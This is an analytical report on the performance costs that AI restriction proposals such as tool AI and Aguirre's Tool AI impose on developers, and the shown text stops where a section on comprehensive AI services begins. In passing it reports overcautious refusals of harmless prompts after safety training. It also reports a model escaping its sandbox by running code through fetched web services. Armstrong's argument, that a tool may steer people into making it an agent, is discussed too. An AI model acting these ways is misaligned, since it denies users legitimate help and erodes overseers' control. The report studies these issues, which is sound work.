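# Which performance costs AI restriction proposals actually impose on developers

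## What does it mean for a restriction to cost a developer performance?

AI restriction proposals aim to make artificial intelligence safer by limiting what a system may do without a person. Five such proposals take quite different forms. Tool AI gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model of general AI from the researcher Eric Drexler, replaces one general agent with a collection of services, each limited to a task. Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group, is trained to estimate what is true and is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. Human oversight laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require that a person can supervise certain AI systems and step in. Autonomy thresholds, which several developers have written into their safety frameworks, are levels of independent ability, often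 in AI research, at which the framework calls for extra safeguards or restraint.

Critics often object that a restriction will fail or do harm because unrestricted rivals will outperform whoever accepts it. This competitiveness objection is a claim about lost performance, and a restriction can cause that loss in different ways. It may rule out a training method and so make the model less able, limit what people do with the model without changing it, or hold back an unchanged model for some months. The loss may also fall on different companies. The developer trains the model or builds the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or product. OpenAI is both when it sells a chatbot built on its own model, while a bank that rents the same model is only a deployer.

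### How a model is made and put to work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the computing, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The small models that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better and longer material in a stage called midtraining. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model to imitate example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next usually comes reinforcement learning, in which the model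 tries out answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score depends on what the output achieved, such as a passed test or an approved answer, the method is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. Developers rely heavily on it to teach reasoning and long tasks.

On its own, a trained model only produces text. To make it act, a developer or deployer wraps it in a scaffold (some companies say "harness"), the ordinary program code that calls the model, gives it tools and controls what happens to its outputs. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses such code to take actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages. How much scaffold it needs depends on the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that earlier versions struggled to play the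 video game Pokémon FireRed even with a scaffold that gave them many extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. A scaffold can also contain a guardrail, a check that blocks an output or action when its estimated risk is too high.

### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

The cost of making an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate on AI safety, defines it broadly as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that does what the people responsible for it intend. The cost may be developers' time, computing or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to skip alignment, to a total loss of performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned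 system and none. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax, accepting it and reducing it.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is how much less the aligned model can do than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Leike estimates that aligning InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI built from GPT-3, cost perhaps 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop and took about nine months. Later tooling cut the time to about three months.

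Leike also proposed a way to express a performance tax in money. If the aligned model has to run twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. (The post's second example, in which the model runs four times on a tenth of all tasks, gives a tax of 40%, but counting only the extra runs, as in the first example, would give 30%.) This conversion works only when extra attempts can close the gap, and they can't make up for a tool that a rule forbids the model to use.

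How much performance a company can give up depends on how easily its customers can switch suppliers. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where switching is easy. The tax can also be negative, meaning the model improves. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because raw models have only learned to predict text and are hard to steer.

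*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes three ways a system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it can exist as soon as they do or not much later. How much each quality matters depends on the contest. In one scenario, a system that passes a certain level of ability improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, the economy speeds up over several decades and fills with billions of agents, so price and ability decide nearly everything and the date hardly matters. Kokotajlo stresses that these scenarios are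 illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that a loss of the same size can be decisive in one contest and trivial in another. The competitiveness objection is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies the contest.

Neither scheme asks at what point in a model's life the loss arises, which is what one needs to know about a restriction. Three other terms do that work:

- A *training cost* is performance lost because a restriction rules out some way of training the model. Only retraining recovers it.
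- A *deployment cost* is performance lost because a restriction limits how a trained model is used. Lifting the restriction recovers it without retraining.
- A *delay cost* is the time by which a restriction postpones training, release or internal use, whatever the model can do afterwards.

The delay cost corresponds fairly closely to Leike's time-to-deployment tax and to a loss of date competitiveness. It is a little wider, because a restriction can also hold up a training run before it starts, or keep a finished model from the company's own staff. The match is looser elsewhere. Leike's performance tax, like Kokotajlo's performance competitiveness, takes in both training and deployment costs. The benchmark scores that InstructGPT lost during fine-tuning were a training cost. Leike's other example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more cautious safety measures than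 its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, and that was at least partly a deployment cost. (Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too.)

Development taxes and cost competitiveness concern money, for which this report has no separate term. For instance, the wages of people who approve an agent's actions are an expense. They become a deployment cost when they leave a deployer on a fixed budget able to get less work done.

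### Sorting a cost by what recovers it

A restriction's performance cost is a deployment cost if lifting the restriction restores performance with the same weights, and a training cost if restoring it requires retraining the model.

Anthropic's release of June 2026 is an unusually clean case of a deployment cost. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model in two forms. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers are used to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The pair allows a same-model comparison, which measures one trained model with and without a restriction and so isolates the deployment cost. According to Anthropic, more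 than 95% of Fable sessions involve no hand-over, and in those the two forms perform effectively alike. On tests of offensive hacking, with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress. The restriction therefore removes almost no performance for most customers but almost all of it for someone paid to break into computer systems, so an average over all sessions would be misleading for both.

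Anthropic had also accepted worse performance in deployment in exchange for a shorter delay. It tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. It has since reversed part of that loss. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, under safeguards that the company calls equally robust.

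The Chinese developer Moonshot used training to address the same worry about hacking. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, it removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Those 9.5 points are a training cost, and Moonshot intended the loss. Reversing it would take further training rather than a change of settings, and outsiders can attempt this too because Moonshot makes the weights public.

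The two kinds of performance loss can look the same to a user. A chatbot may refuse a harmless question because a classifier in front of the model blocked it or because the model learned to refuse during training. Switching off the classifier restores the answer only in the first case.

Performance losses from training also vary widely in how much work it takes to undo them. A developer who dislikes the effect of an hour's fine-tuning can restore the weights saved beforehand, but loses the benefits of the fine-tuning too. If a restriction ruled something out throughout pretraining, the developer has to pretrain again from scratch, which would take 20,000 chip-hours even for a model as small as those Tice and colleagues trained.

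Many proposals restrict both training and deployment, and the performance lost to one restriction depends on the other. V(training, deployment) denotes performance, with each stage either free or restricted. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| V (invented scores) | Deployment free | Deployment restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Training free | 80 | 65 |
| Training restricted | 70 | 62 |

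Restricting only deployment lowers performance by 80 − 65 = 15 points, and restricting only training lowers it by 80 − 70 = 10. Restricting both lowers it by 80 − 62 = 18, which is 7 less than the sum of the separate losses, because the two restrictions partly take away the same thing. If a model never learned to work alone for hours, a rule against letting it do so removes little. For the same reason, the deployment rule lowers performance by 15 points on the freely trained model but by only 70 − 62 = 8 on the restricted one. A developer already under the deployment rule loses only 65 − 62 = 3 more points by accepting the training restriction as well.

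Adding up separately measured losses would overstate the joint loss in this example. The sum can also understate the joint loss if a good scaffold can make up for gaps in training and good training can make up for a thin scaffold. Removing either one then does little harm, but removing both does a lot. The only way to find out which case applies is to test all four combinations of restricted and unrestricted training and scaffolding, two of which require a second model trained under the training restriction.

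A little evidence supports the pattern in the table. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, letting them keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A rule against such notes would therefore reduce the stronger model's performance three times as much as the weaker model's. This is one game, and the developer's own test, but the result is what one would expect if better training and freer use reinforce each other.

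### What a measured training cost looks like

Much of the research on performance lost through training is about safety training, in which a developer teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers in this area use "alignment tax" (or "safety tax") in a narrow sense. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after), where Φ is the model's score on a set of general benchmarks (fixed tests of ability) before and after safety training. A positive Δ means the model scored lower after the training.

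The performance cost is not always positive. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the earlier findings. InstructGPT's scores fell on some public language tests, and mixing pretraining text back into the training recovered much of the loss. In another set of experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights but slightly improved models with 13 and 52 billion. By the early 2020s, one could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking as models grew.

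Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, came later. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one of them, the openly available s1.1-32B, separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, with five passes over each set. Each example pairs a harmful question with a refusal. The refusals come after a short, fixed thought in DirectRefusal, which the researchers assembled themselves, and after a long chain of reasoning in SafeChain. They measured ability as average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), doctoral-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They measured safety by counting the model's harmful answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

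DirectRefusal cut s1.1-32B's harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model from which s1.1-32B was trained had scored 40.8% before any reasoning training, so about ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight chips removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain reduced both figures by less, leaving harmful answers at 30.8% and accuracy at 56.3%.

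These two losses aren't directly comparable, because one of the two models still answers nearly a third of harmful prompts. Canale suggests measuring how much ability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety, which would make such results comparable. Larger losses also didn't reliably bring more safety. A different reasoning model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA under SafeChain, while its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

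Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate step. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weakened that conclusion. The researchers suspected that much of the harm came from the training examples, which other models had written in a style unlike that of the model being trained, so they first had the model rephrase each example in its own words. On a smaller relative of the same reasoning model, this recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, a more carefully built dataset. In every case the model still finished 9 to 16 points below where it had started.

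Other groups changed the training step. Each step moves the model's weights in some direction, and a direction that makes the model safer may also make it worse at mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use small samples of general tasks to estimate which directions matter for general ability, then remove the part of each safety step that lies along those directions. With this correction, the model Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of its skill at following instructions. But its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 73.5 to 70.6, compared with 72.1 after ordinary safety training. The method also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it partly replaced what Leike calls a performance tax with a development tax.

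*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a related correction into reinforcement learning. If a safety step would hurt reasoning, the method removes only the conflicting part. Otherwise, it leaves the step unchanged. The table lists the result for a model with 7 billion weights alongside the others.

| Study and model | What the score measures | Before | After ordinary safety training | After the 2026 method |
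|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 32.5 or 56.3, by dataset | none tried |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5, 40.7 or 21.1, by dataset | 48.7, 44.1 or 42.3 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

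In the last row, the performance loss appears almost eliminated, and for the model with 14 billion weights the average rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. On a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But averages can hide larger drops on individual tests. The score on LiveCodeBench, one of the coding tests included in the 64.8 average, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

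More seriously, none of these ability tests measures how often the model refuses legitimate questions. Safety training raised the 7-billion-weight model's refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on harmless prompts designed to catch needless refusals. Extra training on harmless prompts brought this down to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The matching safety scores suggest that the impressive 64.8 belongs to the version that refuses nearly half of these prompts. For a customer, a refusal is a total loss of performance on that question, however well the model would have answered it. Leike had warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that refusals of legitimate requests might add a performance tax that the usual comparisons leave out.

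Two further results suggest that losses of a few points are now common. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested another safety fine-tuning method on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights and found changes in MMLU between −3.15 and +0.69 points. Tice and colleagues intervened during pretraining, making about 1% of the text invented documents in which AI systems behave well. Their model then chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, down from 45%, and after post-training it scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower across seven benchmarks. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so part of that difference may be chance. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises developers to measure safety and usefulness together and not to presume that one must fall when the other rises, which seems right given this evidence.

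None of these figures measures how much performance a developer would lose under any of the five proposals. Safety training is applied to a model that has already learned everything else, and the loss is a side effect that better methods can reduce. A proposal that forbids a way of training removes a source of ability from the start, and correcting the training step may not restore it. Most of the models were also small by 2026 standards.

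### When a limit on use changes what gets trained

The sorting rule holds the weights fixed, but developers decide what to train for based partly on how people will be able to use the model. Training a model for long independent work is expensive, and it pays off because someone will let the model work that way. If a law or a company's own policy requires a person to approve each step, much of that return disappears.

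A rule that restricts only deployment can also lower performance by leading a developer to skip training, as the invented scores show. Suppose that no rule restricts training, and that the lower row of the table represents a model whose developer left out the training for long independent work. That training raises performance from 70 to 80 if deployment is unrestricted, but only from 62 to 65 if deployment is restricted. If the training costs as much as 5 points are worth to the developer, an unrestricted developer pays for it, while a restricted one skips it and ends up at 62. If the restriction is later lifted, performance rises at once to 70, but the other 10 points require a new round of training.

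It is hard to say how large this effect is in practice. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, which suggests that a limit that cuts work into short supervised pieces removes the tasks where better training helps most. But a developer trains one model for many customers and for its own staff. A limit on a single hospital would barely change the developer's incentive to train for those tasks, while a limit across a large market, or on the developer's internal use, could change what the next model learns. The effect would also be slow to appear, because existing models keep their abilities. A same-model comparison made soon after a rule takes effect will correctly measure the performance lost in deployment but miss any effect on the next model.

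## What is lost when an AI may advise but not act?

The idea of tool AI began as an objection to another safety plan. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a general AI to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and hoped to find a function that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky replied that most software instead leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

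### What Karnofsky and Aguirre would forbid

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, which is the only step the proposal forbids. The tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well.

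Karnofsky's proposal allows several things that people tend to associate with agents. The tool normally works from a fixed data set, but it may have a set of safe, simple actions, chosen in advance, for collecting more data. It can recommend that a person collect anything else it needs. Developers can drop human review of a kind of request once that review has proved unnecessary. A tool may even take part in improving itself, provided that the process stops after a set number of rounds and yields another tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* leaves this out and relabels such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Karnofsky set no rule about training. His proposal assumed that programmers write the scoring step and the execution step separately, so they can leave out the second.

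In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much larger set of rules. Governments would stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would steer them towards "Tool AI". Until countries agreed otherwise, no system could use more than 10²⁷ operations in training or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Below those caps, the requirements would depend on how many of the three properties are strong.

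| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

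Developers of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm whether or not they were at fault. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

Aguirre's Tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's. It includes a bidding program that acts alone in auctions, because its job is narrow. Aguirre's closest equivalent to an AI that only advises is the passive system, which must be "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. Similarly, a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform tasks with many steps. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy. A 2026 model that works alone for hours when given a scaffold would count as strongly autonomous rather than passive,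 even if its current deployer only lets it answer questions.

### Two versions of tool AI

Karnofsky's rule is about how people run a system, while Aguirre's passivity test is about what the system could do if someone ran it differently. They lead to two versions of tool AI that limit performance in different ways.

A *use-restricted tool* is a model that its developer may train in any way, including with outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks. Once deployed, it may only answer questions. This version of the restriction lowers performance in deployment.

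A *training-restricted tool* follows the same rule in use, but its developer also gives up the kinds of training that make a model good at acting. It therefore imposes a training cost as well as a deployment cost. Aguirre doesn't list forbidden training methods, but a developer who wants a capable, general model to count as passive has few ways, other than giving up this training, to ensure that a modest modification won't turn it into an agent. The developer also faces a delay cost, because such a model, though passive, is strong in two properties and so needs registration, an approved safety case and audits.

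The training-restricted version looks like the worse trade-off, and the case for it rests on doubts about whether restricting use is enough. Aguirre assumes that if people can strip the guardrails from a widely available model, they will. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If that is right, a use-restricted tool may be an agent that currently lacks the means to act. Karnofsky argued that a tool's answers can be trusted because the software has no goal that a misleading answer would serve. That is easy to accept for Google Maps, but much harder for a model that was rewarded in training for getting results. His safety argument therefore fits the training-restricted version better, even though his rule permits the use-restricted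 one.

### Gwern's argument from speed

The best-known objection to tool AI comes from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both because no person slows down their actions and because agents become more intelligent.

The argument from speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of a job's time that a person takes up, and let s be the factor by which the AI speeds up the rest. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

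1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

The person also becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, of which a person takes 6. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI's part becomes ten times faster, the job takes 5.4 + 6 = 11.4 minutes, and removing the person now saves more than half. Gwern adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

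The alleged cost is a deployment cost. It applies to both versions of tool AI, since both leave the action to a person, and the delay disappears if someone lifts the rule. The cost's existence is hard to deny, but its size varies enormously with the work. Amdahl's law can also weaken the case for agents. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is an AI that picks out promising drug molecules, which doctors then test in patients. The trial takes most of the time, so an agent that could order the trial itself would save only the time a doctor needs to read the recommendation and act on it.

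One of Gwern's commercial examples is about how an AI is trained, not whether it may act. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But viewers still chose what to click, so the new system was, roughly, a use-restricted tool trained like an agent. The improvement is therefore evidence of the performance that a ban on such training might sacrifice, not evidence that viewers were slowing the system down.

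### Gwern's argument from intelligence

Gwern regards the second argument as the more important. An AI that can choose its data, computation and experiments learns more from the same resources, so the ability to act makes it better even at answering questions. The gain from choosing data can be very large. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off point on a line by asking which side of it various points lie on. With randomly chosen points, the number of answers needed to reach an error rate ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the system always asks about the middle of the remaining interval, the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, it needs about ten answers instead of about a thousand. Real problems are rarely this simple, but the same principle makes adaptive medical trials more efficient than fixed ones.

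The essay applies this idea to choices at many levels, from the inner workings of a neural network to experiments in the outside world. Much of what it calls agency is allowed under both versions of tool AI.

| What the system chooses | Gwern's examples | Use-restricted tool | Training-restricted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to process, and for how long | Attention, adaptive computation | Allowed | Allowed |
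| Which data to learn from, and how to design the network | Active learning, architecture search | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
| What to look up while answering | External memory, databases, the internet | Allowed if approved in advance | Allowed if approved in advance |
| What to try during training | AlphaGo's games against itself | Allowed | Forbidden |
| What to do in the world once in use | Trading, driving | Forbidden | Forbidden |

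Attention, for instance, is the mechanism a language model uses to give more weight to some words in a text than to others. Every chatbot that people now use as a tool relies on it. The second row is less clear-cut only because a developer might hand the design work to an AI agent, which would then need its own permission.

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, is Gwern's main example of learning by acting. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. A developer barred from training a model through its own actions would lose that second stage, and the resulting loss in performance may be large. A tool restricted only in its use would lose nothing. In the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo chose the moves and a member of DeepMind's team placed the stones, which made the program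 no weaker. Aguirre names AlphaGo as an example of Tool AI because it is narrow and easy to control. Gwern and Aguirre use the program to argue for opposite conclusions, but they don't disagree about it, because Gwern is describing how it learned and Aguirre is describing what it can do.

Gwern also offers a proof, which the essay calls trivial. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can, and the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also shows only that restricting the best possible system can't improve its performance. It doesn't show how large the loss is, and an agent with ordinary training may fall well short of the best one.

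### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has answered the argument from intelligence. Barak argues that prediction on very large bodies of fixed data is the most effective known way to turn computing into intelligence, and that agents are a specialisation built on top of it. When GPT-3.5 was current, Barak put the predictor's share of the computing behind such a chatbot at 99.9% and called the rest a light adapter. Part of the reasoning is that training a large model takes trillions of small corrections, and a developer cannot get that many by having the model act and waiting to see how each action turns out.

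If Barak is right, the training-restricted version loses far less intelligence than Gwern expects. The speed argument still applies, and Barak accepts that agents are useful and that a world restricted to tools would not get the same economic benefits.

The reply has a gap, because a training stage's share of computing does not show how much it adds to a model's ability. A short final stage can determine whether anyone can use what the model learned earlier. Developers' practice has also changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research together. How much outcome-based reinforcement learning adds has to be measured, and the answer bears on Scientist AI even more directly than on tool AI.

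Barak's view also poses a problem for Aguirre's passivity test. The lighter the adapter that turns a predictor into an agent, the less a developer gives up by leaving it out, and the more easily someone else can add it. Gwern had already noticed how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. A training restriction that reduces performance very little may therefore fail to produce a model that stays passive under modest modification.

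### Why Armstrong's argument concerns safety

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, has a title like Gwern's but a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This may not be obvious from the plan. It might have people copy the software into an agent as one step among many, or lead them to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

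A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still make it an agent. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. That concern seems to apply particularly to Karnofsky's proposal, which removes human review gradually.

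Armstrong's conclusion that the restriction may not hold is about safety, and it doesn't measure how much a developer loses while the restriction does hold. The deployment cost for a task is the difference in value between the best plan overall and the best plan that keeps the AI an adviser. If that difference is close to zero, the tool has no particular reason to recommend that it be allowed to act. Armstrong's argument therefore assumes a substantial deployment cost, without providing evidence of one.

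### Scores with and without tools

Developers publish tests of the same model with and without tools, which come close to addressing this question. Here, "tools" means programs that the model itself can call, such as a web search or a system for running code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on ArXivMath, a benchmark of 49 problems from recent mathematics research. Mythos 5.1 solved 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. With four runs per problem, that is 179 correct attempts out of 196 without tools and 184 with them, a difference of five.

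The gap is larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and 64.5%, according to a Hacker News commenter's list of figures from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card*.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
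|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.33% | 93.88% | 2.55 |

Three pairs of scores on two tests are too few to show that better models need tools less. Anthropic also changed the exam's conditions between models, allowing Mythos Preview 3 million tokens per question with tools and Fable 5.1 only 1 million.

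For questions like these, the gaps probably overstate what a use-restricted tool would lose. Karnofsky would let a tool make simple, safe look-ups, and web search seems to qualify. But it is hard to decide which look-ups are safe. Anthropic found in internal tests that a model that could fetch any web address could use outside services to run its own code beyond the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For the exam, Anthropic therefore limited fetching to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

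A restriction can also raise costs. *A²FM* (2025) describes a model that can answer by reasoning alone, by calling tools, or by choosing a mode for each question. A correct answer cost an average of $0.00889 with reasoning alone, $0.00732 with tools, and $0.00487 when the model chose the mode. Confining the model to reasoning would raise the cost of a correct answer by about 83% compared with letting it choose.

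Tools don't always help. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares a tool-using agent built on DeepEyesV2, a model that works with images, with a reasoner that uses only text. The agent did better on 4 benchmarks and worse on 10. The differences ranged from +8.8 points on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, to −7.1 on WeMath, a mathematics test, and averaged almost exactly zero. The agent also generated more text on every benchmark. The text-only reasoner isn't the same agent with its tools switched off, so training may explain some of the differences. Still, Gwern's proof depends on agents learning when not to use their tools, and these results are what one would expect if they don't reliably learn this.

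### What a person can carry out, and at what price

All the Claude scores above come from questions, the kind of task where a model that may only answer does best. Much of the work companies want from agents takes more than an answer. Anthropic's September system card also covers FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks, such as translating a large scientific program into another programming language. The strongest models often work on one task for nearly 20 hours. A score without tools would mean little here, because the model has to run the software repeatedly to find out whether it works.

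A model that may advise but not act can still do such tasks if a person runs each command it recommends and pastes back the result. If the person does this faithfully, the model receives the same information and can do equally good work. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar environments by acting in them, and its score depends on how many actions it needs. If a person entered Astra's moves by hand, Astra would in principle get the same score, but the test would take much longer.

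When an AI may only advise, a person has to carry out its actions, which takes a lot of time on long tasks. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark of realistic tasks that take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. If a person needed two minutes for each call, an average task would take three hours of their attention, while an agent would need none of it. The survey also reports that when tools respond quickly, small models can do better by trying more things in the time available, whereas slow tools favour larger models that plan well and make fewer calls. Since a person would be a very slow tool, a use-restricted rule would probably hurt small models that work by trial and error more than larger ones that plan carefully.

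People can reduce the delay by carrying out more of the advice at once. Someone who runs a whole program the model wrote, for example, sets off hundreds of actions with one click. This recovers most of the lost time but gives up most of the control, since few people will check every line. Aguirre worries about this outcome, in which the human's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". How much performance a use-restricted tool loses in deployment therefore depends partly on a choice about how much a person must do between answers.

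An AI that can only advise may still be valuable. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Aguirre's essay on what to build instead, argues that medicine and science already have brilliant people, and that giving them powerful tools would preserve most of the benefits of AI. It concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". One recent trial gives a rough idea of how much experts can gain while they direct the work. TheZvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of the trial, in which specialists had 16 hours to complete a research task with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The participants weren't limited to asking for advice, so an advice-only tool might have helped them less.

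### Does Gwern's objection meet the cost?

Gwern's argument from speed is a good objection to Karnofsky's proposal, which reduces performance in deployment, mostly by making the AI wait for a person. The delay is prohibitive in high-frequency trading, serious in long software tasks, and slight where the product is an answer or where events in the world move slowly anyway. Gwern's argument from intelligence mostly does not apply, because Karnofsky left developers free to train a tool AI as they liked. A model does lose the chance to run experiments while working on a problem, but on hard exam questions, even banning it from using any tools lowers scores by only a few points.

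Both arguments apply against a training-restricted tool. Aguirre's passivity test pushes developers towards that kind of tool, so the critics have a stronger case against *Keep the Future Human* than against the proposal Gwern was answering. How much stronger depends on whether Barak is right about where a model's intelligence comes from.

The argument from intelligence could eventually apply to the use-restricted version too, if a rule against acting covered so much of the market that developers stopped paying to train models to act.

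## What is lost when one general agent is replaced by many limited services?

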